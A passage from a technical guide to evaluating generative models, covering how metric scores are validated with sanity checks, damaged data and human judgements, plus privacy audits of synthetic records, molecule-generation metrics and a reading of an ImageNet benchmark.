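The lack of an agreed definition is a harder problem, because the existing definitions can contradict each other. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' experiment, the models with the lowest test error generalised best by the usual standard, but by the two-model test they had already become too dependent on their training images. Gili and colleagues describe another conflict, in which a model sees every valid example in training and learns the distribution perfectly. Under learning theory this is excellent generalisation, but under their own framework the model can't generalise, because it has no valid examples left to discover.

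## How a metric is itself validated

A score meant to detect dropped modes may miss them, and its value does not reveal the failure. Researchers therefore test the scores themselves. One test is to damage data in a known way, such as by deleting every photograph of one breed of dog, and check whether the score gets worse as the damage increases. Another is to score a group of models and check whether the results agree with a slower, more trusted method, such as asking people which images look real.

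When researchers test a metric on deliberately damaged data, they know the right answer, but the damage may not resemble the errors that trained models make. Comparing the metric with a standard tests it on those errors, but a flawed standard can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Fifteen sanity checks

Räisä and colleagues start from six requirements for any score of generated data:

- purpose: it measures something of direct practical interest, gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or follows a better measure that is impractical to compute;
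- hyperparameters: it has few settings, and their effects are clear;
- data: it needs no more real examples than the user has;
- bounds: it has a clear worst value and a clear best value;
- invariance: it stays the same under changes that don't affect quality, such as reordering the columns of a table;
- computation: it runs in a reasonable time.

The comparison covered six pairs of scores, each with one score for fidelity and one for coverage. Five are familiar: precision and recall; density and the coverage score; integrated α-precision and β-recall; symmetric precision and recall; and P-precision and P-recall. The sixth, precision cover and recall cover, disregards regions with very little probability. The comparison excluded a pair based on topology because it had not finished after 30 minutes on 1,000 two-dimensional points. Precision, recall, density and the coverage score together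 took less than 0.1 seconds.

Most of the 15 checks come from earlier papers, and each uses artificial data with one fault. In one check, the real data are 1,000 draws from a Gaussian, and the generated data are 1,000 draws from an identical Gaussian with a different mean. The generated mean moves from far below the real one to far above it. A program averages the score over ten repeats and applies two main criteria:

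- For purpose, the score must be at least 0.2 higher when the means coincide than at either extreme.
- For bounds, it must be within 0.05 of 1 when the means coincide, and within 0.05 of 0 at both extremes.

A score has to pass in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. All twelve scores met the purpose criterion, but only density, coverage, precision cover and recall cover met the bounds criterion.

The correct score for coverage is sometimes debatable. If the generated distribution is much wider than the real one, it covers all the real data but rarely produces a typical value. Räisä and colleagues accept either a high or a low score in such cases, as long as the score is consistent.

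Adding up their results gives these numbers of passes:

| Pair | Purpose, fidelity (of 14) | Purpose, coverage (of 14) | Bounds, fidelity (of 13) | Bounds, coverage (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, recall | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Density, coverage score | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Integrated α-precision, β-recall | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Precision cover, recall cover | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Symmetric precision, recall | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
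| P-precision, P-recall | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

P-precision and P-recall pass the most purpose checks and the fewest bounds checks. They usually move in the right direction, but a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Density and the coverage score do best on bounds, but density, which is about 1 for identical distributions, reached about 200 in some checks with many dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the best attainable integrated α-precision was about 0.5 in several checks, which would indicate bad data with fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can establish whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another.

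The individual results are more useful than the totals, because several checks test variations of one fault and few users care about every fault. For example, integrated α-precision, precision cover and symmetric precision failed all three checks that involve dropped modes. A model that drops modes can still produce realistic samples, so a low score on one of these metrics doesn't necessarily mean that the samples look unrealistic.

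### Faults that every score missed

All twelve scores failed the purpose criterion on three kinds of data.

The first case is data with one wrong dimension among many correct ones. Real and generated data are Gaussian in up to 1,001 dimensions and differ only in the first, where their means are 6 standard deviations apart. That dimension alone is enough to tell real examples from generated ones almost perfectly, but most of the scores use distances over all dimensions. In 1,001 dimensions, the average squared distance is 2 × 1,001 = 2,002 between two real examples and 2,002 + 36 = 2,038 between a real and a generated one, which makes the distance less than 1% longer. Squared distances also vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 89, so the extra 36 is hard to detect.

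Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing. Both were near 0, the correct value, with the fewest and the most extra dimensions, but fluctuated in between. Räisä and colleagues attribute this partial success to the metrics' feature network, which learned to separate the data along the important dimension. For a table, comparing the columns one at a time would find the fault without a network.

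Overlapping hypercubes cause a different difficulty. Real and generated data each fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the cubes share a fifth of their volume. A fifth of each set therefore lies inside the other's cube, so fidelity and coverage should both be 0.2. In one dimension, the cubes are intervals shifted by 0.8. In 64 dimensions, a shift of only 0.025 along each axis gives the same overlap. The total distance shifted is then 0.2, while two random points in a cube are about 3.3 apart. No score stayed close to 0.2 across all the tested dimensions, and none had settled by 1,000 examples when both sets grew together.

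Whether this is a fault of the scores depends on what fidelity means. If fidelity is measured by shared volume, a sample just outside the cube counts as completely unrealistic. That is right for a hard limit, such as the maximum dose of a drug, but a photograph that differs imperceptibly from a possible photograph is still a good sample.

The scores also failed to distinguish rounded from continuous values. If a column in the real data counts hospital visits, a generated value of 2.37 is impossible, so fidelity should be 0. But if there are 1,000 values with a standard deviation of 1,000, neighbouring values are about 2.5 apart even near the centre, while rounding moves a value by only 0.25 on average. A score based on distances to neighbours can hardly detect such a small change. Most of the failures occurred only when the rounding was this fine, and a simple test for whole numbers would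 catch them.

All six coverage scores also failed a check in which one wide cluster replaces two real ones. The pass criteria may partly explain these failures. A score passed only if it stayed constant to within 0.05 or fell by at least 0.2, so a fall of 0.1 counted as a failure.

### Are artificial data a fair test?

Räisä and colleagues answer several objections to their checks, including that simple distributions don't resemble real data. They reply that artificial data isolate a single fault and provide a known right answer, and that a score that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. The reply is convincing for outliers, because Salvy and colleagues found that density fails in the same way on real images. It is less convincing for checks with many equally important dimensions, since the features of photographs may vary mainly along a few. An artificial test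 can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

Critics could also reject individual checks as irrelevant or badly designed. Räisä and colleagues answer that every score fails so many checks that removing a few would not make it acceptable. This argument is weakest for P-precision, which fails five purpose checks. Two of those use the hypercubes and one uses rounded values, so rejecting these three leaves only two failures. P-precision would still fail most of the bounds checks.

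The last objection is that a flawed score can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, and don't want reviewers to reject every new score that fails a check. Their claim is more modest than their paper's title suggests, namely that users need to know which faults a score misses and whether those faults matter for their data.

### Damaged graphs and brain scans

Damage tests can also start from real data. *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues, 2022) tested scores for models that generate graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. This field depends heavily on its scores because few people can judge by eye whether a graph is realistic.

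The usual method for scoring generated graphs computes a separate MMD for each of three properties: the number of links per node, how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and the frequency of four-node patterns. Thompson and colleagues compared these measures with scores from image generation, which they computed on features from a graph network with random weights.

Two tests reduced the variety in a set of real graphs that had been sorted into clusters. The first imitated a loss of variety within modes by replacing every graph in a cluster with a copy of the cluster's central graph, in more and more clusters. The second imitated mode dropping by deleting whole clusters and filling the gaps with duplicates of the remaining graphs. Separate tests of fidelity mixed in random graphs or rewired links at random. The table gives the average rank correlation between the amount of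 damage and the score. It is 1 if the score gets worse at every step, and negative if the score tends to improve as the damage increases.

| Score | Fidelity tests | Variety tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD of links per node | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MMD of linked neighbours | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| MMD of four-node patterns | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Precision | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.93 |
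| Coverage score | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| MMD with Gaussian kernel | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Two of the three usual measures detect unrealistic graphs almost perfectly, but all three are poor at detecting lost variety. The three can also conflict. When Thompson and colleagues compared two generators, each at two stages of training, each measure gave a different model the best score.

A rank correlation measures only whether the score moves in the right direction, so a score that changed from 0.500 to 0.501 as the data lost nearly all their variety could still get a perfect 1. Both variety tests create exact duplicates, which shrink the balls that recall uses, sometimes to a radius of zero. Recall's 0.93 may therefore partly reflect the duplicates, and recall might respond less to a generator that produces similar but not identical graphs.

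In medical images, the damage that matters may be tiny. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered brain scans and measured the effect on common scores and on a segmentation network, which outlines tumours or blood vessels. The usual measure of an outline's accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area the outline shares with the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. Generated images have no correct outline, so they trained another network to predict the Dice score and used its predictions throughout.

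| Change to the real scans | Predicted Dice before | Predicted Dice after | FID and KID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest blurring of tumour edges | 0.948 | 0.845 | almost unchanged |
| Strongest noise of the kind typical of MRI | 0.907 | 0.451 | clearly worse |
| 45% of scans replaced with training scans | 0.907 | 0.909 | better |
| Rarest arrangement of one artery removed | 0.907 | 0.904 | better |

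Nearly all the scores failed to detect the blurring of tumour edges, which matter to surgeons and radiotherapists. In the last two rows, FID and KID improved even though the set had become worse.

The segmentation test also did not detect these last two problems, because it scores each scan separately. If every remaining scan is easy to segment, the average stays high no matter which scans are missing or where they came from. Recall seemed to be a better indicator of the missing artery type.

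Deo and colleagues also tested trained generators of blood-vessel scans. The predicted Dice score was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder and 0.67 for a GAN, yet the GAN scored better than the autoencoder on several distances. The Dice predictor was trained on real scans, so its predictions for generated ones may be less reliable.

### Misaligned brain scans and expert labels

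Twining and colleagues tested specificity against a standard that relies on expert labels. They wanted to evaluate registration, which warps scans of different people so that the same structure appears in the same place in each. The usual check is to have experts label the structures in every scan, then measure how well the labels overlap after alignment. Labelling takes a lot of work, especially in three dimensions.

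One way to assess the alignment of scans without labels is to build a generative model from the aligned scans and compute its specificity. If the scans are badly aligned, the model learns the misalignment as if it were real variation, and its samples lie further from the training examples.

To find out whether specificity can replace the labels, they misaligned scans by known amounts:

1. Align 274 brain scans and take the same flat slice from each, cropped to 141 by 141 pixels. Every slice comes with expert labels for tissues such as the cortex and thalamus.
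2. Choose a fixed group of slices, for example ten.
3. Apply a different random, smooth warp to each slice and its labels, scaled so that pixels move by a chosen average distance of up to 3 pixels. The warps leave the skull in place, because its strong edges would make misalignment too easy to detect.
4. Measure the overlap of the labels. For one structure in two slices, this is the shared area divided by the area that either label covers. A weighted formula combines all the structures and slices.
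5. Build a model of the warped slices' brightness patterns, generate 50,000 samples and compute their specificity.
6. Repeat with new random warps and other distances, then plot specificity against overlap.

At average displacements of 0.375 pixels or more, specificity worsened almost linearly as overlap fell. Other group sizes, up to 50 slices, and other weightings of the structures gave similar results. Below 0.375 pixels, specificity improved because of the blurring described earlier, so the measure cannot detect such small misalignments in this test. Twining and colleagues argue that any measure that depends on the images' overall spread would have the same problem.

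The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend on the displacement. Any two measures that steadily worsen with displacement will correlate strongly when it varies from almost nothing to 3 pixels. Ranking real algorithms is harder, because their errors differ in kind as well as in size.

Twining and colleagues therefore aligned 36 three-dimensional scans with five methods. The people scanned were aged 4 to 83, and some had conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Experts had labelled 18 structures. The cortex and white matter make up more than 80% of the labelled volume, so the researchers weighted the structures to keep these two from dominating the result.

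| Method | Label overlap (higher is better) | Specificity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid: each point can move almost freely | 0.611 | 0.131 |
| Groupwise: align all scans to their evolving average | 0.564 | 0.162 |
| Pairwise, first reference scan | 0.546 | 0.173 |
| Pairwise, second reference scan | 0.553 | 0.174 |
| Affine: only shift, rotate, stretch or shear the whole scan | 0.335 | 0.367 |

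The two rankings differ only in the order of the pairwise methods, whose specificities are too close to separate given their standard errors of 0.0006 and 0.0005. The correlation between the two columns is −0.998 with the poor affine method and −0.99 without it, so the agreement doesn't depend on that method, although four methods are very few for a correlation.

This is good evidence that specificity can rank registration methods for brain scans, but much weaker evidence that it works as a score for image generators. All five generative models were of the same simple kind and differed only in how their training data was aligned. For instance, none of them could have failed by copying the training set.

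### People as the standard

For photographs, the obvious standard is human judgement. Stein and colleagues ranked 41 models by human error rate, the share of images that people misclassified as real or fake. They compared this rate with 17 scores and tried nine encoders. They counted a correlation as strong if its absolute value was at least 0.5 and its p-value was at most 0.05.

No common score correlated strongly with human judgement on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms when computed with Inception-v3 features. The Fréchet distance correlated much better when computed with DINOv2 features. CLIP and MAE features also matched human judgement better than Inception-v3 features. DreamSim, which combines encoders trained on human judgements of similarity, also did well, except on ImageNet.

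The choice of distance mattered much less than the choice of encoder. With the same encoder, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to an infinite sample and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the models in practically the same order. Precision, which is supposed to measure fidelity alone, did not consistently follow the human error rate even with the better encoders.

Stein and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for FID's disagreement with people. FID also depends on coverage, so it might be right to penalise a model with realistic but repetitive images. To test this, they computed the Vendi Score separately for each ImageNet class. The variety of GigaGAN's images differed more from that of real photographs than the variety of most diffusion models' images did, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. Lost variety therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. (The Vendi Score of all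 classes together would have been misleading. It was usually higher for DiT with strong guidance, although the images within each class were more alike.)

The other possibility was that people mistake unusual images for fake ones, which would count against models with more variety. On average, 13 people had judged each real photograph, so the researchers could check whether people mistook rare photographs for fakes more often than common ones. They found no sign of this.

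The correlations were calculated from only 13 models for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, 9 for faces and 8 for bedrooms. With eight models, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to reach a p-value of 0.05, so a weaker one could be real and still not be significant. Much of the disagreement also comes from comparing diffusion models with GANs. People found diffusion models more realistic on every collection except faces, where the difference was not significant, while FID often gave GANs better scores.

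*Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for FID. In the study, 20 people judged photographs and GAN-generated faces as real or fake. FID reliably ranked the overall quality of the generated faces, but it missed local defects in glasses and skin texture, which disproportionately affected people's judgements.

The two studies are compatible because Nierula and colleagues compared only GANs, and FID's main error in the larger study was to favour GANs over diffusion models. FID could miss the defects because it compares averages over the whole set. Distorted glasses on a small share of the faces hardly change the score, but a person who sees one such face can reject it immediately.

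### Usefulness as the standard

Many medical researchers generate images to train other networks, so they care less about whether the images fool people than about whether they improve that training. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common scores predict this improvement for retinal images.

Their larger experiment used photographs of the back of the eye. The training set contained 78,537 images without signs of glaucoma warranting referral and only 2,616 with them. The researchers generated 75,921 more glaucoma images to balance the classes, trained two classifiers on the combined set and tested them on real images. They repeated this with ten versions of StyleGAN3, saved at different stages of training, and seven versions of Medfusion, a diffusion model, using 5 to 250 denoising steps.

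In a smaller experiment, a third generator, also a diffusion model, produced cross-sections of the retina with labelled layers. Wu and colleagues trained two segmentation networks on 200 of these images and tested them on 50 real ones. They again compared seven versions with different numbers of steps.

To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which considers the models two at a time. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Converting the reported values back into pairs gives these results for FID:

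| Generator | Versions | Task | Pairs where the better FID meant better task performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN3 | 10 | glaucoma classification | 7 of 45 |
| Medfusion | 7 | glaucoma classification | 13 of 21 |
| Diffusion model for cross-sections | 7 | layer segmentation | 12 of 21 |

For StyleGAN3, the version with the worse FID usually produced the better classifiers. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, since the FIDs ranged from 17 to 176. The other six scores, including KID, CMMD, FLD and a Fréchet distance with an encoder trained on retinal images, gave almost the same result.

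The diffusion models provide weaker evidence. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with only seven versions, a significant result would require at least 18 of the 21 pairs to agree. Medfusion's last three versions also had nearly equal FIDs, between 67.8 and 68.9, so their order means little. These experiments show that FID is not a dependable guide to usefulness, but they can't rule out a moderate relationship between the two.

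The seven scores mostly agreed with one another, with a τ above 0.5 in all but one of the 63 pairwise comparisons. Agreement between several such scores does not independently confirm that they are right, because they can all be wrong about usefulness together.

Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the reversed StyleGAN3 ranking: low variety, too few difficult cases, and images that don't match their labels. The design of the experiment may also contribute. About 97% of the glaucoma images in the combined training set were generated, while all the images of the other class were real, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise generated images instead of glaucoma. How much this harms the classifier may depend on the version of the generator.

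Using an encoder trained on images from the same field does not reliably solve the problem either. Besides their own result with the retinal encoder, Wu and colleagues cite a study of radiology images in which an encoder trained on medical scans matched human judgement less closely than one trained on ImageNet.

### What a correlation with a standard proves

A strong correlation shows that the score ranked a particular group of models in roughly the same order as the standard did. This can mean little, as the worked example shows. If the standard is the share of a model's values that lie in one of the two real ranges, Fresh, Copier and Half get 1 and Off-target gets 0. Their specificities are 1.33, 0, 1.00 and 9.86, so the correlation with the standard is −0.99, which is almost perfect because lower specificity is better.

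This correlation is due entirely to one model, Off-target. The other three models are equal by the standard, but specificity ranks Copier first. A few very bad models can make a score look well validated even if its ability to rank good models is untested, so a validation study should also report how well the score ranks the best models among themselves.

A score can also correlate with human judgements without measuring the intended property. As a generator trains, its images often become both more realistic and more varied, so a score that responds only to variety would agree with human judgements of realism. It would fail to track realism across models that trade one property for the other, such as the same generator with weak and strong guidance.

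New kinds of model can also break a metric's agreement with human judgement. FID ranked faces from GANs well but scored diffusion models inaccurately, whose errors are different. Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 after comparing nine encoders on the same 41 models, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller on models they didn't test. Because they released their images and human judgements, others could run a stricter test by choosing the encoder using only GANs and then checking it on diffusion models.

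Moving a metric to another field changes both the images it scores and the standard for judging it. For photographs, a good score should follow what people notice. In the retinal study it should have followed the benefit to a classifier, and in the tumour scans it should have detected a blurred edge. Evidence that a metric works for one of these uses doesn't carry over to the others, so each field needs at least a small validation study with its own data and purpose.

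Even within one field, a validated score can lose its value once developers train models to improve it. The best model trained with FD-loss, for example, has a lower FID than real photographs, but people preferred the photographs.

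## Choosing a set of scores and reading them together

The worked example has one good model and three faulty ones. The table below lists their main scores, with Train as the reference set and Held-out as the control.

| Set | Fréchet distance | Specificity | Generalisation distance | Precision | Recall | Coverage score | Vendi Score | Copying test, z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
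| Held-out | 0.04 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.08 | – |
| Fresh | 0.04 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.08 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.99 | −2.88 |
| Half | 399 | 1.00 | 13.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.71 | −0.96 |
| Off-target | 0 | 9.86 | 10.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.38 | 2.88 |

Lower is better for the two mean distances and the Fréchet distance, and z should be near 0. Each score fails to detect at least one faulty model. Copier does well on everything except the copying test, and Half passes the copying test.

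Precision, the coverage score and the copying test together identify all three. Copier fails only the copying test, Half fails only on coverage, and Off-target fails on all three measures. Coverage and the copying test are enough to identify Off-target because it reaches no real data at all, but they may not be enough for a model that is only partly off target. A model that returned Fresh's six values, plus the number 19 six times, would have a perfect coverage score and an unremarkable z of 1.7, so only its precision of 0.5 would clearly reveal the fault.

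Some single numbers can flag all three models. Transport Novelty Distance ranked Fresh first, and the generalisation distance also works if the evaluator treats a value far below the control's as a warning. But neither number shows what is wrong with a model, only that Half and Off-target both look bad.

The best fidelity and coverage scores depend on which errors matter. In their checklist for practitioners, Räisä and colleagues prefer precision, P-precision and P-recall for finding dropped or invented modes, but advise against precision and recall if the data contain outliers. P-precision and P-recall suit both cases, but for ranking models, not for approving one. They also recommend computing every suitable score and checking whether the scores lead to the same conclusion.

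### Ranking image models

A researcher who wants to claim that one image model is better than another could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the reference set, the number of samples and the preprocessing, and recompute the rival models' scores from their samples.
2. Compute FID for comparison with older papers, and a Fréchet distance with an encoder that none of the models used in training.
3. Compute a fidelity score and a coverage score.
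4. Score the same number of unused real images as a control.
5. Compare the distances from generated and held-out images to the training set, using SSCD features, and look at the closest pairs.
6. Repeat the comparison with another reference set.

The choice of reference set can change how models rank. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) compared four latent diffusion models on four data sets. The newest, LDM-3, had the worst FID on all four but the highest precision. Its coverage was among the best on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of objects from around the world, but the lowest on ImageNet and COCO.

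Text-to-image models also need a score for how well each image matches its prompt, and here too, different scores can rank models differently. On GeoDE and ImageNet, LDM-3 came last on one such score and LDM-1.5 came last on another, although the two models were close.

The results don't support a general claim that one model is better if the ranking changes with the encoder or reference set, or if the gap between models is no larger than the spread between repeated runs. They may still support a narrower claim, such as better fidelity on one data set. If the closest pairs of generated and training images include near copies, the researcher can't claim that the model reliably generates new images, however good its other scores are. A claim that people find the images more realistic requires human ratings.

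### Releasing synthetic records

A hospital or statistics office wants to publish records that are useful but reveal nothing about individuals. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, does not count randomly sampled rows of real data as synthetic, which rules out a model like Copier. It also calls for a detailed assessment of disclosure risk before public release.

To check whether the synthetic data are useful, the office should compare them with the real data one column at a time, look for impossible values, and compute a fidelity score and a coverage score. The most direct test is to run the intended analysis on the synthetic records, such as training a model to predict readmissions, and check the result on held-out real records.

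Privacy needs a separate test. A common one, like the copying test above, compares distances to the training set, and passes the data if their 5th percentile is at least as large for synthetic records as for held-out ones. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, showed that data can pass this test and still reveal who was in the training set. For older kinds of generator, they used this membership inference attack:

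1. Choose a person's record. Train 1,000 generators on similar data, including the record in half of the training sets, and generate a synthetic data set with each.
2. In every synthetic data set, count the rows that match the person's record on random subsets of the columns.
3. Train a classifier to predict from these counts whether the record was included.
4. Test the classifier on 1,000 more generators, half of them trained with the record.

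In one experiment, they attacked each of 1,000 US census records in turn. Every synthetic data set passed the distance test, yet the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54. With 1,000 test generators, an AUC of 0.6 is more than five standard errors above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The most exposed record in the study shows why distances can fail. It was the only one in the census data with "Holland-Netherlands" as its native country. Generators trained on this record produced the value in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. The value's presence in synthetic data therefore reveals that the person's record was in the training data, even if the rest of the synthetic row is nothing like theirs.

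The attacker in these experiments knew the target's full record and had similar data and the same type of generator. The training set was also small, and one record may have less influence on a generator trained on more data. The experiments still show that passing the distance test is not enough to justify a release.

Counting exact matches isn't enough to assess privacy, because two people can share the same values by chance, and a data set without matches can still leak information (*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026). *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* distinguishes three risks: identifying a person, learning that they were in the training data, and learning something else about them. A privacy audit should state which of these risks it tested.

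An evaluation should also include a positive control. *CoRTeC* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers presented 900 real training rows as synthetic to test whether their attacks would detect them. Three of the four attacks did so on both data sets. If an attack misses such an obvious leak, its failure to find others is no evidence of safety.

*Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Yu, 2025) found little consensus on how much risk is acceptable, so the office should set its limit before the audit. It should stop the release if any attack exceeds that limit, if a rare value exposes someone, or if no attack detects the positive control. A clean result covers only the attacks tried. An office that needs a guarantee can use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output.

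### Generating molecules and materials

Teams searching for new drugs usually start with three fractions, which *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) treats as a minimum. Validity is the share of generated molecules that obey the rules of chemical bonding. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that are distinct, and novelty is the share of those distinct molecules that are not in the training set.

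These fractions can hide a poor yield. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 molecules. If 500 are valid, 450 of those are distinct, and 405 of those are new, then uniqueness and novelty are both 90%, but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) avoids this by dividing the number of valid, distinct and new molecules by the number requested, which gives 40.5% here.

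The number of molecules evaluated also affects the scores. Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, analysed about a billion designs from models trained on molecules that act on one of three proteins. They measured similarity to the training molecules with the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which compares features from a neural network trained on molecules. The distance fell as they added designs and levelled off only above 10,000, but studies typically evaluate 1,000 to 10,000. Adding designs also lowered uniqueness and could change the ranking of the models.

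As a control, Özcelik and Grisoni scored held-out active molecules and inactive ones. For two of the three proteins, the inactive molecules appeared closer to the active training molecules than the held-out active ones did, because there were up to ten times as many inactive molecules. They recommend comparing equal-sized sets of at least 100,000 designs and using uniqueness only to check for severe repetition. The number of distinct substructures ranked the models more consistently than uniqueness did.

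Researchers often report the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique and new. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) explains that this share depends on the reference set, on how similar two structures must be to count as the same, and on whether novelty is measured over all samples or only stable ones. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) states the reference for each part separately and scores real test crystals as a baseline.

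The team should therefore compute the yield per request, a similarity score and a diversity score, and run equal numbers of held-out active and inactive molecules through the same process. If the active molecules don't do better on a score, the team can't use it to select active candidates. A molecule that differs from a known one by a single atom counts as new, so the team should also measure the distance to the nearest known molecule. It shouldn't claim real novelty for a near copy, or claim that a molecule works before testing it in the laboratory.

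### Reading the ImageNet benchmark

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues published a benchmark of ImageNet models that includes their own Chamfer scores. They compared 100,000 images from each model with 100,000 training images, using DINOv2 features rescaled to length 1 and k = 1. The table shows averages over three sets of samples. Chamfer scores are multiplied by 100. Lower is better for the Chamfer scores and the two Fréchet distances.

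| Model | FID | DINOv2 distance | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| Priming-L, 1 step | 0.93 | 88 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| IMM, 2 steps | 3.67 | 230 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 72.10 | 56.95 |
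| IMM, 4 steps | 2.19 | 163 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 67.01 | 55.63 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss, 1 step | 0.43 | 36 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 52.02 | 51.83 |

DiT-XL/2 scores clearly better than StyleGAN-XL on every metric based on DINOv2, although their FIDs are similar. The Chamfer gap remains with k = 3 and with unscaled features. We can safely conclude that DiT-XL/2 is better on both fidelity and coverage as measured with DINOv2.

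The encoder probably explains most of the disagreement. FID uses a different encoder, and the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 separates the two models just as clearly. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the Chamfer formula is better than the Fréchet formula.

Priming-L is harder to judge. Its FID is less than half that of DiT-XL/2, but DiT-XL/2 scores better on precision and Chamfer-Fidelity, so Priming-L probably has lower fidelity. The evidence on coverage is mixed, because DiT-XL/2 is better on Chamfer-Coverage by only 0.3% and Priming-L has better recall. Priming-L also scores better on the DINOv2 distance, possibly because that distance is more sensitive to the proportions of different kinds of image.

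Vashist and colleagues treat this last result as evidence against the DINOv2 distance. That assumes their own metric is right, and the benchmark has no human ratings or other independent standard to test that assumption. They also conclude that models with few sampling steps still perform worse than those with many. This is true of Priming-L and IMM, but the one-step pMF-H with FD-loss beats DiT-XL/2 on both Chamfer scores.

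They regard it as a fault that recall peaks at two steps for IMM, since more steps usually improve a model. But to two decimals, recall is the same at two and four steps and only 0.01 lower at eight. This small drop could reflect a real loss of variety, because better images are not necessarily more varied. Chamfer-Coverage improves with each increase in steps, but this may partly reflect fidelity, since more realistic samples also tend to lie closer to real images. We can't tell from the data which score describes IMM's coverage correctly.

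None of these scores penalises copying. By a rough estimate, a program that returned random training images would have the best Chamfer-Fidelity in the unscaled version of the benchmark, where the best model has 28.72 and DiT-XL/2 has 31.76. The benchmark doesn't include real images as a control, but another experiment with unscaled DINOv2 features measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest of 50,000 randomly drawn training images as 26.80. With 100,000 images, the distance would be shorter.

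By the same estimate, no model has yet scored better than real images on Chamfer-Fidelity with DINOv2, so the metric still has room to distinguish good models, which FID no longer has.

### What to report

Readers can check a comparison like this only if the report states:

- the reference set, its size, and whether the model was trained on it;
- how many samples the researchers requested and how many they scored, including failures and any filtering;
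- the exact encoder, the preprocessing, and any rescaling of the features;
- k, or the kernel bandwidth or matching tolerance, and the model's sampling settings;
- the number of repeated runs, and whether each run trained a new model or only drew new samples;
- the uncertainty of each score and of the differences between models;
- the score of an equal number of held-out real examples.

Retraining a model and drawing new samples from it measure different uncertainties. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* uses three training runs with 25,000 requested molecules each, so the spread of its scores includes differences between trained models. Vashist and colleagues drew new samples from the same trained models, so their standard deviation of 0.02 for the Chamfer-Fidelity of DiT-XL/2 doesn't show how much the score would change after retraining. They report nearly everything else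 on the list, but not the score of held-out real images.
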